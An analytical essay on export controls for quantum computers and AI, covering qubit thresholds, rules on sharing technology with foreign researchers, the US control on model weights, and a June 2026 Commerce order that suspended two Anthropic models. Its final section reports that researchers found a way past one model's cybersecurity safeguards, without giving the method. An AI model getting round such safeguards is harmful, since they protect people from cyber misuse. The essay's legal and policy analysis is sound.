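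- A qubit is *fully controlled* if operators can calibrate it, set its starting state, operate on it and read the result.
- Qubits are *connected* if the machine can carry out an operation on any two of them, even if it has to go through others to do so.
- A qubit is *working* if it computes as accurately as the system's specifications require.
- The *C-NOT error* is the average error rate of a basic operation on two neighbouring qubits, which flips the second if the first is 1.

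| Physical qubits | Licence needed if the C-NOT error is at or below |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The maximum error rate at which a quantum computer is controlled rises tenfold at 100 qubits. In November 2025 Quantinuum announced Helios, a machine with 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08% for two-qubit operations. That rate is above the limit for a machine of its size, so Helios falls outside the control. With two more qubits and the same error rate, it would need a licence.

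BIS allows for more errors in larger machines because they can use spare qubits to correct or reduce them. The entry covers several ways of building a qubit, including superconducting circuits, trapped ions and light. It leaves out annealing machines, a more specialised type that searches for the best solution to a problem by letting the qubits settle into a low-energy state.

### Why 34 qubits

For more than a year, no government publicly explained the figure. *New Scientist* asked dozens of countries for its scientific basis, and Britain refused to give one, citing national security, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations*. Christopher Monroe, a physicist who co-founded the quantum computing company IonQ, told the magazine, "I have no idea who determined the logic behind these numbers." *Multiple nations enact mysterious export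 controls on quantum computers* reports his guess that governments wanted to restrict machines too large for an ordinary computer to simulate. He objected that a machine can be impossible to simulate and still be useless, and that limiting research on such machines would stifle innovation.

The arithmetic only partly supports Monroe's guess. A full simulation of *n* qubits requires storing 2ⁿ numbers. For 34 qubits that is about 17 billion numbers, which take up about 275 gigabytes at the usual precision. This is far too much for a laptop but not for a large server. Each extra qubit doubles the requirement, which reaches about 18 million gigabytes at 50 qubits. Simulation therefore becomes impossible only well above 34 qubits.

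BIS gave a partial explanation in September 2024. It had determined that "a near-term generation" of quantum computers would have at least 34 qubits at the specified error rates, and that such machines were sophisticated enough to justify a control. It also argued that a small machine with very accurate qubits might be easier to scale up than a larger, less accurate one. This argument fits the table better than Monroe's guess does, because the ability to simulate a machine would not explain why the control covers the smallest machines only at the lowest error rates. But BIS did not say why it chose 34 qubits rather than 30 or 40.

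Nguyen argues that governments were responding to an imagined future for quantum computing, and that the controls mainly regulate the exchange of knowledge among researchers because no useful machine exists yet. The article emphasizes the 2,000-qubit figure, which nobody had reached, but that figure appears only in the last row of the table. Governments also listed equipment that laboratories were already buying. The American entries include powerful refrigerators that cool qubits to within a tenth of a degree of absolute zero, chips designed to work at very low temperatures, and specially purified silicon and germanium.

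Nguyen's point about knowledge is stronger, because the American rule also covers the software and technology for developing or producing qubit chips and the equipment that controls them. An engineer's unpublished notes on making such a chip can therefore need a licence before any controlled machine exists. The usual exemptions for published information and open research still apply, though they are narrower in Europe than in the United States.

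### The American licence exception

BIS's rule requires a licence to send the listed quantum items to any country. BIS presumes approval for a group of mostly allied countries and refusal for China, Russia and others that it considers a security concern. It decides the remaining applications case by case.

Under an exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC), exporters do not have to apply for a licence to send an item to a country that has equivalent controls on it. BIS publishes a table of which countries qualify for which items. According to The Quantum Insider, the countries covered include Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. A company in Colorado could send a listed refrigerator to a qualifying country without applying for a licence, but would have to apply to send one to an ally that had not yet controlled refrigerators.

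The exception gives other governments a reason to copy the American entries exactly, because companies and laboratories in their countries then get American equipment sooner. BIS can add a country to the table without waiting for Wassenaar. The 2018 export control statute still requires the United States to seek a multilateral control on these items, but BIS can apply its own rule without one.

### Foreign researchers in American laboratories

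Under the ordinary deemed-export rule, an American company would need a licence before showing controlled quantum technology to many of its foreign employees. BIS removed most of that burden in three ways.

1. Employees and contractors already working for an organisation on 6 September 2024 can keep their access to the technology, including later versions of it, without a licence.
2. New employees from most countries do not need one either.
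3. For new employees from China, Russia and the other countries of concern, BIS issued a general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for. It does not cover people on the Entity List or certain other restricted lists.

An employer using the general licence must report to BIS every year, giving much the same information as in a deemed-export application. It must also tell BIS within 30 days if a covered employee's employment ends. BIS can then require a licence for anyone whose access seems to threaten national security.

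Suppose a company in Chicago hires a Chinese physicist in 2025. It can show her an unpublished design for a controlled qubit chip, provided it reports doing so. If it emails the same design to her former colleague in Hefei, it needs a licence that BIS would probably refuse. If she instead works at a university on research meant for publication, her results are outside the EAR and the university has nothing to report.

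BIS explained at unusual length why it had not been stricter. It said that quantum computing depends on discoveries from laboratories around the world, that there are too few experts, and that more than half of American degrees in the field go to temporary residents. It added that foreign companies were becoming more attractive to these graduates, partly because of uncertainty over American immigration policy. Requiring licences only for employees from countries of concern would still, it said, be "devastating to the continued progress of future developments".

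Other parts of the same rule were stricter. For a new type of transistor, the general licence covers people from countries of concern only if they already had their jobs. For metal 3D printers, BIS said it lacked comparable information and imposed the ordinary deemed-export requirement for nationals of those countries. The quantum industry may have been treated better partly because it had shown officials how much it relied on foreign staff. That treatment may not last, since BIS asked for comments on what would happen if it withdrew the general licence.

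### The European list of 2025

The separate national controls caused problems inside the EU because a buyer refused in one country might find a supplier in another. The Quantum Insider describes a similar gap between Britain and Finland. Britain refused Oxford Instruments a licence for equipment ordered by the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. The academy then reportedly bought refrigerators from the Finnish company Bluefors before Finland had fully implemented its controls.

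In a white paper of January 2024, the European Commission had suggested adding such items to the common list. But Article 17 of the dual-use regulation lets the Commission amend the list only within the scope of commitments that member states have accepted, chiefly in bodies such as Wassenaar. According to the European Commission (2025), Russia's behaviour had made agreement there difficult. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". This gave the Commission a legal basis for controls that Wassenaar as a whole had not adopted.

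The European Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November, after the European Parliament and the Council had two months to object. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes it as the first EU list to include items not agreed in the international regimes. These items have their own "500 series" of codes, with quantum computers under 4A506. The introduction to the Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) still describes the whole list as implementing "internationally agreed dual-use controls".

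The change gave the EU a single text that applies directly in all 27 member states. But the member states had acted first, and the Commission needed their agreement before it could follow. National officials still decide individual licences, so two countries can apply the same entry differently.

The EU has since used this route again. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) describes a list that took effect on 20 November 2026 and adds more chip-making equipment and electronic components to the 500 series. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK Update Their Respective Dual-Use Export Control Lists* explains that Britain copied the 2025 entries on 16 December 2025, replacing its own quantum controls with the 500 series, partly to keep the rules in Great Britain the same as those in Northern Ireland.

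### Australian and Japanese rules on sharing knowledge

Australia and Japan have also extended their laws, in different ways, to some conversations inside the country. Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 took effect on 1 September 2024, with criminal penalties from March 2025. It requires a permit to give controlled technology to a foreign person in Australia, much like the American deemed-export rule. It also covers some transfers between foreign countries after an item has left Australia, and some services related to military goods.

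The act was part of AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It exempts most transfers to the other two countries, which loosened their own rules for Australia in return. Citizens and permanent residents of 25 listed countries can receive technology in Australia without a permit. After universities objected to an early draft, the government also exempted fundamental research. An Australian laboratory may find it easier than before to work with Americans, but harder to work with Chinese colleagues on anything it does not intend to publish.

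Japan's change, in force since 1 May 2022, depends on a person's foreign ties. Previously, a foreigner who had lived in Japan for six months or worked for an organisation there generally counted as a resident, and no licence was necessary to share technology with them. The trade ministry now requires one if the resident is under strong foreign influence, which covers someone who:

- works under a contract that puts them under the control of a foreign government or company;
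- gets at least a quarter of their annual income from a foreign government;
- acts in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

These conditions apply to Japanese citizens too. A Japanese professor with a large salary from a Chinese state programme could need a licence to receive technology that a Chinese colleague without such ties could receive without one.

### Coordination or a patchwork

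The controls on equipment look coordinated. The participating countries use nearly the same thresholds, and most have made trade among themselves easier. Besides the American exception, the EU has a general authorisation, EU001, that covers exports of the new items to the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Australia and some other partners, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). Governments could not have closed the gap between Oxford Instruments and Bluefors without some such coordination.

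Coordination has not kept China from obtaining the technology. The Quantum Insider reports that within two years of the first controls, Chinese organisations were making their own refrigerators for quantum computers in factories. RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain* argues that the restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories to work with domestic suppliers, though government support had laid the groundwork years earlier.

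For joint research, "patchwork" is the better description, because countries that agree on qubit controls have very different rules about showing controlled technology to foreign employees. Suppliers of a confidential project might be companies in Chicago, Delft, Sydney and Tokyo, each with a newly hired Chinese physicist who needs to see the same controlled chip design. In Chicago, the employer reports her access to BIS. In Delft, showing her the design is not an export. In Sydney, the employer would normally need a permit, while in Tokyo the requirement depends on who else pays or directs her. Exchanging the design among the four companies raises further questions, and Pillsbury notes that exporters must still compare the EU, British and American rules.

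Countries outside the group have a different complaint. *Quantum Diplomacy within the Southeast Asia Quantum Ecosystem* (2025) argues that the controls widen the "quantum divide" between countries that have the technology and those that do not. Researchers outside the group cannot count on the exceptions that make the controls tolerable for laboratories in Britain or Japan.

Nobody has properly measured these costs. QuIC, a European quantum industry body, has asked the EU for faster licensing and for EU001 to cover South Korea. Its paper gives no data on how long licensing takes, according to *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026).

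## The American control on AI model weights, 2025 to 2026

BIS published its first control-list entry specifically for AI on 6 January 2020, more than four years before its quantum entries. The entry covered software for finding objects in satellite and aerial images. In January 2025 BIS added the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the largest AI models to the list.

### The 2020 imagery control and the 2018 mandate

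The imagery entry, 0D521, covered only programs that did all four of these things: give users a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object, such as a type of vehicle; adjust those examples to a common scale, colour and rotation; train a neural network on them; and use the network to find the object in other images. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada.

BIS put the imagery entry in a part of the list created in 2012 for temporary controls, where an entry lapses after a year unless officials extend it. This part is meant to let the United States control an item quickly while it asks other governments to do the same. BIS extended the imagery entry more than once.

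Many companies had expected much broader AI controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That November, BIS asked for comments on 14 categories of technology, including AI, for which it listed examples such as computer vision and speech recognition. BIS then used the mandate mostly to control narrow items, such as particular chemicals and chip-design software, many of which other governments had already agreed to control.

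One reason was the statute, which required officials to consider, before adding a control, whether other countries were developing the technology, whether the control would hold back American research, and whether it would work. Broad AI controls did badly on all three because researchers around the world were publishing their methods. Companies and universities also objected to the broad categories. Drafting was another problem, because a list entry needs a technical limit that an exporter can check, and "computer vision" doesn't supply one.

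Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, offered such a limit. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. CEPA's *Curbing Code* identified early signs that officials would also base export restrictions on computing power, and raised the question of how the United States could restrict the movement of software, especially open-source software.

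### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It created a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS warned that such models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

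BIS chose the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish a model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, and others can sometimes work it out when they don't. But without the weights, the architecture produces meaningless output. Someone who steals a copy of the weights avoids most of the cost of training.

Sending controlled weights to any country would have required a licence, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 close allies. Officials would have judged applications by the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. The rule could also have covered weights trained abroad on controlled American chips.

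The control had two important exemptions. Published weights were exempt, however large the model. A closed model also did not need a licence if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model. If a company published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, the threshold for all closed models would rise to that level.

The weights entry also gave BIS a way to restrict cloud computing. Delivering finished weights to a customer abroad was an export, although renting out chips was not. BIS therefore told cloud companies to treat helping certain foreign-owned customers train a model covered by 4E091 as a warning sign. According to the National Law Review, this effectively restricted the training services they could sell Chinese companies, and the loophole reopened when the government abandoned the rule.

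### What 10²⁶ operations means

A common approximation for the computing power needed to train a language model is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, nearly all of them weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It needs about four more to work out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction.

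For models that use only part of the network for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
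| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | 102% |

An H100 chip can theoretically perform about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. If a developer achieves 40% of that, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 98 days on 30,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the final training run would cost about $140 million.

Both real models in the table have open weights, so the control would not have covered them at any size. But they show a weakness in the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was competitive with leading closed models on many tests at the time, although DeepSeek used less than a tenth of the computing power that Meta used for Llama. A closed model trained as efficiently would have needed no licence. A company can easily check whether a model meets the threshold because it knows how much computing power it used, but that figure is only a rough guide to what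 the model can do.

### The end of the control

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The department replied that it had only begun to rescind the rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, but concluded that the decision to stop enforcement was final and that the department should have submitted it to Congress.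 The opinion, which relied partly on the department's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", did not restore enforcement.

BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier planned to rescind only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule, which left some doubt about whether it would rescind the weights control. That control, ECCN 4E091, was still in the regulations but unenforced when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter about two AI models in June 2026.

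In its November 2026 rule on remote computing, BIS formally rescinded the worldwide licence requirement and the Diffusion Rule's other changes, but kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Morrison Foerster confirms that the rescission removed ECCN 4E091. The list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the EAR, so BIS can require a licence for them based on who will receive them or how they will be used.

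### The dispute over open weights

The Diffusion Rule did not restrict open-weight models, but in July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese ones, after the Chinese model Kimi had drawn attention to how good they had become. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* says that officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Chinmayi Sharma reported in Lawfare that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table".

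Nvidia organised an open letter against broad restrictions, and Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed it. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, was then the only leading American developer that had not signed.

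In Just Security that August, Michael Schiffer made probably the strongest case for open release. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build a leading model from scratch, and many can't afford to depend on expensive closed ones. They will adapt open models to their own languages and laws. If American companies stop releasing them, Schiffer argued, these users will choose Chinese models, and China's progress will probably not slow. The top-ranked open-weight model in December 2026 was already Chinese, which supports part of this argument.

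The argument is convincing for an American model no more capable than the Chinese models already available, because withholding it would prevent very little. It is weaker for the first model that could, for example, reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen. Releasing that model would give many people a dangerous ability they could not yet get elsewhere, and the developer could not undo the release.

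Some critics object to open weights for economic reasons. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in leading models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this view misunderstands how markets create value, and argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive AI tools can spread widely. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

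### Where a licence could still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints".

A downloaded model still needs chips to run, so computing hardware is an obvious candidate for control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 13 H100s. Chip controls can make it hard to serve millions of users or to train a successor. They will do little to stop a small group from running the model if it can get a dozen or so chips, far fewer than the 758 H100s it takes to exceed the limit in the November 2026 rule.

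Governments could also restrict the companies that host open models for customers. Truth on the Market says that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. But a user with enough hardware can run an open model without a hosting company.

A licence requirement is most effective before publication, as in the Dutch bird flu case. BIS would need to change its rule on published information, as it did in 2020 with a clause on gun files. A similar clause for weights could keep models above some threshold under export control even after their developers had posted them online. A separate Just Security article warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users were, "destroying the core of open access", and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

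None of these licences would keep a Chinese model out of the United States, because downloading one is an import. To block it, officials would need sanctions or some other power, and Americans might object that they have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from other countries.

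### Whether weights are speech

No appeals court has decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights. The encryption cases, *Bernstein* and *Junger*, concerned source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas. An algorithm sets a model's billions of weights during training, and a person reading them would learn almost nothing. The government could argue that weights are closer to the "purely functional code" that the Third Circuit left unprotected in February 2026.

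There are reasonable arguments that the First Amendment protects model weights. Researchers publish weights as scientific results, and other researchers study them to find out how models work. The First Amendment protects digital films, which are also long lists of numbers that nobody reads. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that an AI model's output is speech. If so, restricting the weights restricts a means of producing speech, which can also raise constitutional problems. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. BIS's classification doesn't help the government's case much either, because the E in 4E091 stands for technology, which export law defines as information.

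Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because a court that decided weights were speech could strike down a system without those protections. BIS's ordinary licensing falls well short of the safeguards that courts require when officials license speech, since the 2018 statute exempts its decisions from most of the usual judicial review. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only "a narrow path" for federal regulation of open-weight models after a series of Supreme Court rulings.

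### Whether the exemption rewards publication

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the Diffusion Rule for leaving most open-source AI development uncontrolled. A related objection is that exempting publication from a control encourages developers to publish. The rule would have treated publication more favourably than some safer ways of sharing a model. For example, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that had trained a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights privately to a university in Nairobi to be tested for dangerous abilities. It would not have needed one to post them publicly, where anyone, including a foreign army, could download them.

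A company that sells access to its model, however, would have had little incentive to publish the weights. Publishing would give competitors a product that might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, while a licence application requires little beyond staff time and some delay. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. The company could therefore reach foreign customers more easily by keeping its weights at home and selling access abroad without a licence.

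Since BIS never enforced the control, nobody could observe whether it changed what developers published. Chinese companies released leading open-weight models without an incentive from American law, so other motives matter more to them. The exemption would probably have most influenced laboratories that already planned to share their weights and had little revenue to lose. After the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, publication became somewhat more attractive to companies selling access, because they could no longer be sure that keeping a model on an American server would avoid a licence requirement.

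## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a confidential letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of them. This was broader than the control on model weights, which BIS never enforced. That control would have applied to copies of a model, and users never receive the weights. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's alert, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular leading AI model.

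### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the letter followed a 24-hour scramble. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. It was an is-informed letter, so it took effect at once, and it covered foreign persons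 everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching off both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first, probably because it had few users and officials could approve each organisation.

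On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach prohibited users. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Nobody has measured the harm from the shutdown, but CEPA argues that it hurt the people who defend computer networks, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

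### Why a rule on nationality became a global shutdown

The letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. A French engineer on a work visa in Boston would have needed a licence to use Fable 5, but an American or a permanent resident would not. An online service can estimate where its users are, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

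Business customers made the problem harder. Suppose a Boston software company had built Fable 5 into a tool for its 200 employees. Anthropic would see requests from one corporate account but not who sent each one or that person's citizenship. Some requests would come from automated programs working for several people at once. Every business customer, including this one, would have had to check its own staff. BIS can fine a company even for an unintentional violation, so Anthropic could not safely leave the models on during those checks.

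The second letter suggests that officials came to accept the difficulty. It let foreign employees of government-approved trusted partners use Mythos 5, so those organisations did not have to sort their staff by nationality.

### The government's reasons and the company's reply

The Commerce Department did not publish its reasons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest account from the government's side, given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. By his account, a partner trusted by both sides showed officials how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, which Anthropic refused to do. He said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*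 (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for damaging the government's trust.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the reported method was narrow, that it led only to minor findings, and that other public models could produce the same results. It also said that no tester had found a general method for unlocking dangerous cybersecurity help, and that no developer could yet make perfect safeguards. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over every narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

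If Anthropic was right about other models, the order did little for security, because foreign users could have switched to models that stayed online, including a Chinese one that Anthropic says it tested. But Anthropic made that comparison itself, and Rasser wrote in July that it was unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. The government also had a reason to treat Fable 5 more cautiously than other models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Officials who heard of one way around those safeguards could not know within a day whether someone would find a more dangerous one.

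Before the withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Neither side has disclosed whether Commerce required any of these promises in return for lifting the controls.

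Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures illegal and baseless (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also welcomed the June letter. These events made the suspicion understandable, but they do not prove that the dispute caused the letter. Two weeks after the letter, the White House also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to restrict a new model, though more gently.

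### The two legal grounds

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited one provision of the 2018 export control statute and one of the EAR.

The statutory provision, section 4817(b)(1), lets the government place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows officials to do this by informing a person that a licence is required, so they may use an is-informed letter. But they must first have identified the technology through a process that includes public comment, and this requirement is harder to meet. In 2018, BIS had asked for comments on AI as a broad category. Commerce would have had to persuade a court that this was enough for a model released three days before the letter.

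Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users, or serving military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

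Commerce could defend the order's worldwide scope as a precaution against users who hide who they are. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Brazil, and a rule limited to Chinese users would not cover him. This argument would justify restrictions in countries where such disguise is likely. It does not easily explain why the order required a licence for Canadian companies or for the British government's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

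Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Those letters restricted items that plainly crossed a border, whereas for Fable 5 Commerce also had to show that something was exported.

### Whether using a model is an export

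Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have meant to control. They differ greatly in how many people they affect and how well they fit the existing rules.

| What the control covers | Who needs a licence | Fit with existing export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who can open them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Good, because whoever has the weights can run the model |
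| Certain answers | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information | Reasonable for those answers, but not for others |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poor, because the user receives only answers |

Commerce took the broadest approach in the letter. Its theory was, in effect, that the models are "technology", or at least items subject to the EAR, that giving someone access to a model "releases" it, and that a release to a foreign person is an export, wherever that person is.

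The first step is uncertain because technology is always technology for some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify one. The Diffusion Rule had classified weights as technology, but not whole models. Still, BIS could probably have written a control on unpublished weights, so better drafting might have fixed this defect.

The second step is the weakest. A user types a question and receives an answer, but doesn't see the weights, the architecture or any source code. BIS's 2016 rule excludes access that is only potential, so the Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release.

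The deemed-export rule's exclusion of object code, in section 734.13(a)(2) of the EAR, supports the same conclusion. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from a program's object code, but BIS does not count that possibility as a release. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives even less than a copy of the object code. The exclusion applies only inside the United States, so sending controlled object code to Berlin is still an export, but a user in Berlin does not receive Fable 5's code either.

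Commerce's theory also conflicted with BIS's advisory opinions on cloud services, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies relied on them widely, and according to Mayer Brown all three were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026. Such opinions answer questions about particular facts, and BIS may change its position. But a confidential letter to one company is an odd way to do so, because it left other cloud companies to guess whether the old advice still applied to them.

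In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein says the House thought this necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The bill is evidence of how legislators understood the law, but not proof, because Congress sometimes passes bills to confirm a power that an agency already has.

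It is hard to argue that the exemption for published information covers Fable 5. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic because so many people could use the model, but the exemption requires that the public can get the technology or software itself, and Anthropic let people use the model without giving them a copy. That fact does support the separate argument that nothing was released.

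### The best argument for Commerce

Commerce's best reply would probably have relied on distillation. A laboratory in China could send Fable 5 millions of questions and train its own model on the replies to give it similar skills. The laboratory would gain some of what makes Fable 5's weights valuable without ever seeing them. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this to its models. Commerce could argue that if enough answers can reproduce a controlled ability, selling answers to everyone gradually reveals the technology.

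The argument is strong against a customer who collects answers in bulk to train a model, but much weaker against a French engineer who asks for help with a spreadsheet, because the few answers she receives reveal almost nothing about how to build Fable 5. Harvard Law Review also questions why the possibility of distillation should count as a release when the possibility of reconstructing source code does not. Distillation was also not the problem that officials had raised with Anthropic. A control aimed at distillation could have limited bulk use without affecting ordinary users.

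A second argument is that the model's output may itself be an export. The cloud services in BIS's advisory opinions mostly stored or processed customers' own data, but an AI model can give customers technical knowledge they did not have. Export law already controls some of that knowledge. For example, an unpublished explanation of how to defeat a phone's protections can be controlled technology under the intrusion-software entries. If Fable 5 wrote such an explanation for a user in Moscow, Anthropic might well have exported it, just as if an employee had emailed it.

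This is a more natural reading of the law than the theory that access is a release, but it would support only a much narrower order. Most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with controlled items. Even for intrusion software, the American licence exception lets companies send the technology to most private users in friendly countries. To justify blocking everyone, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact the two sides disputed.

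The law in force in June probably did not treat ordinary remote use of a model as an export. Commerce had a much stronger case for restricting foreign employees who could access the weights. Rozenshtein warns that such a restriction could have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. BIS did not rely on the letter's theory in its November rule on remote computing.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

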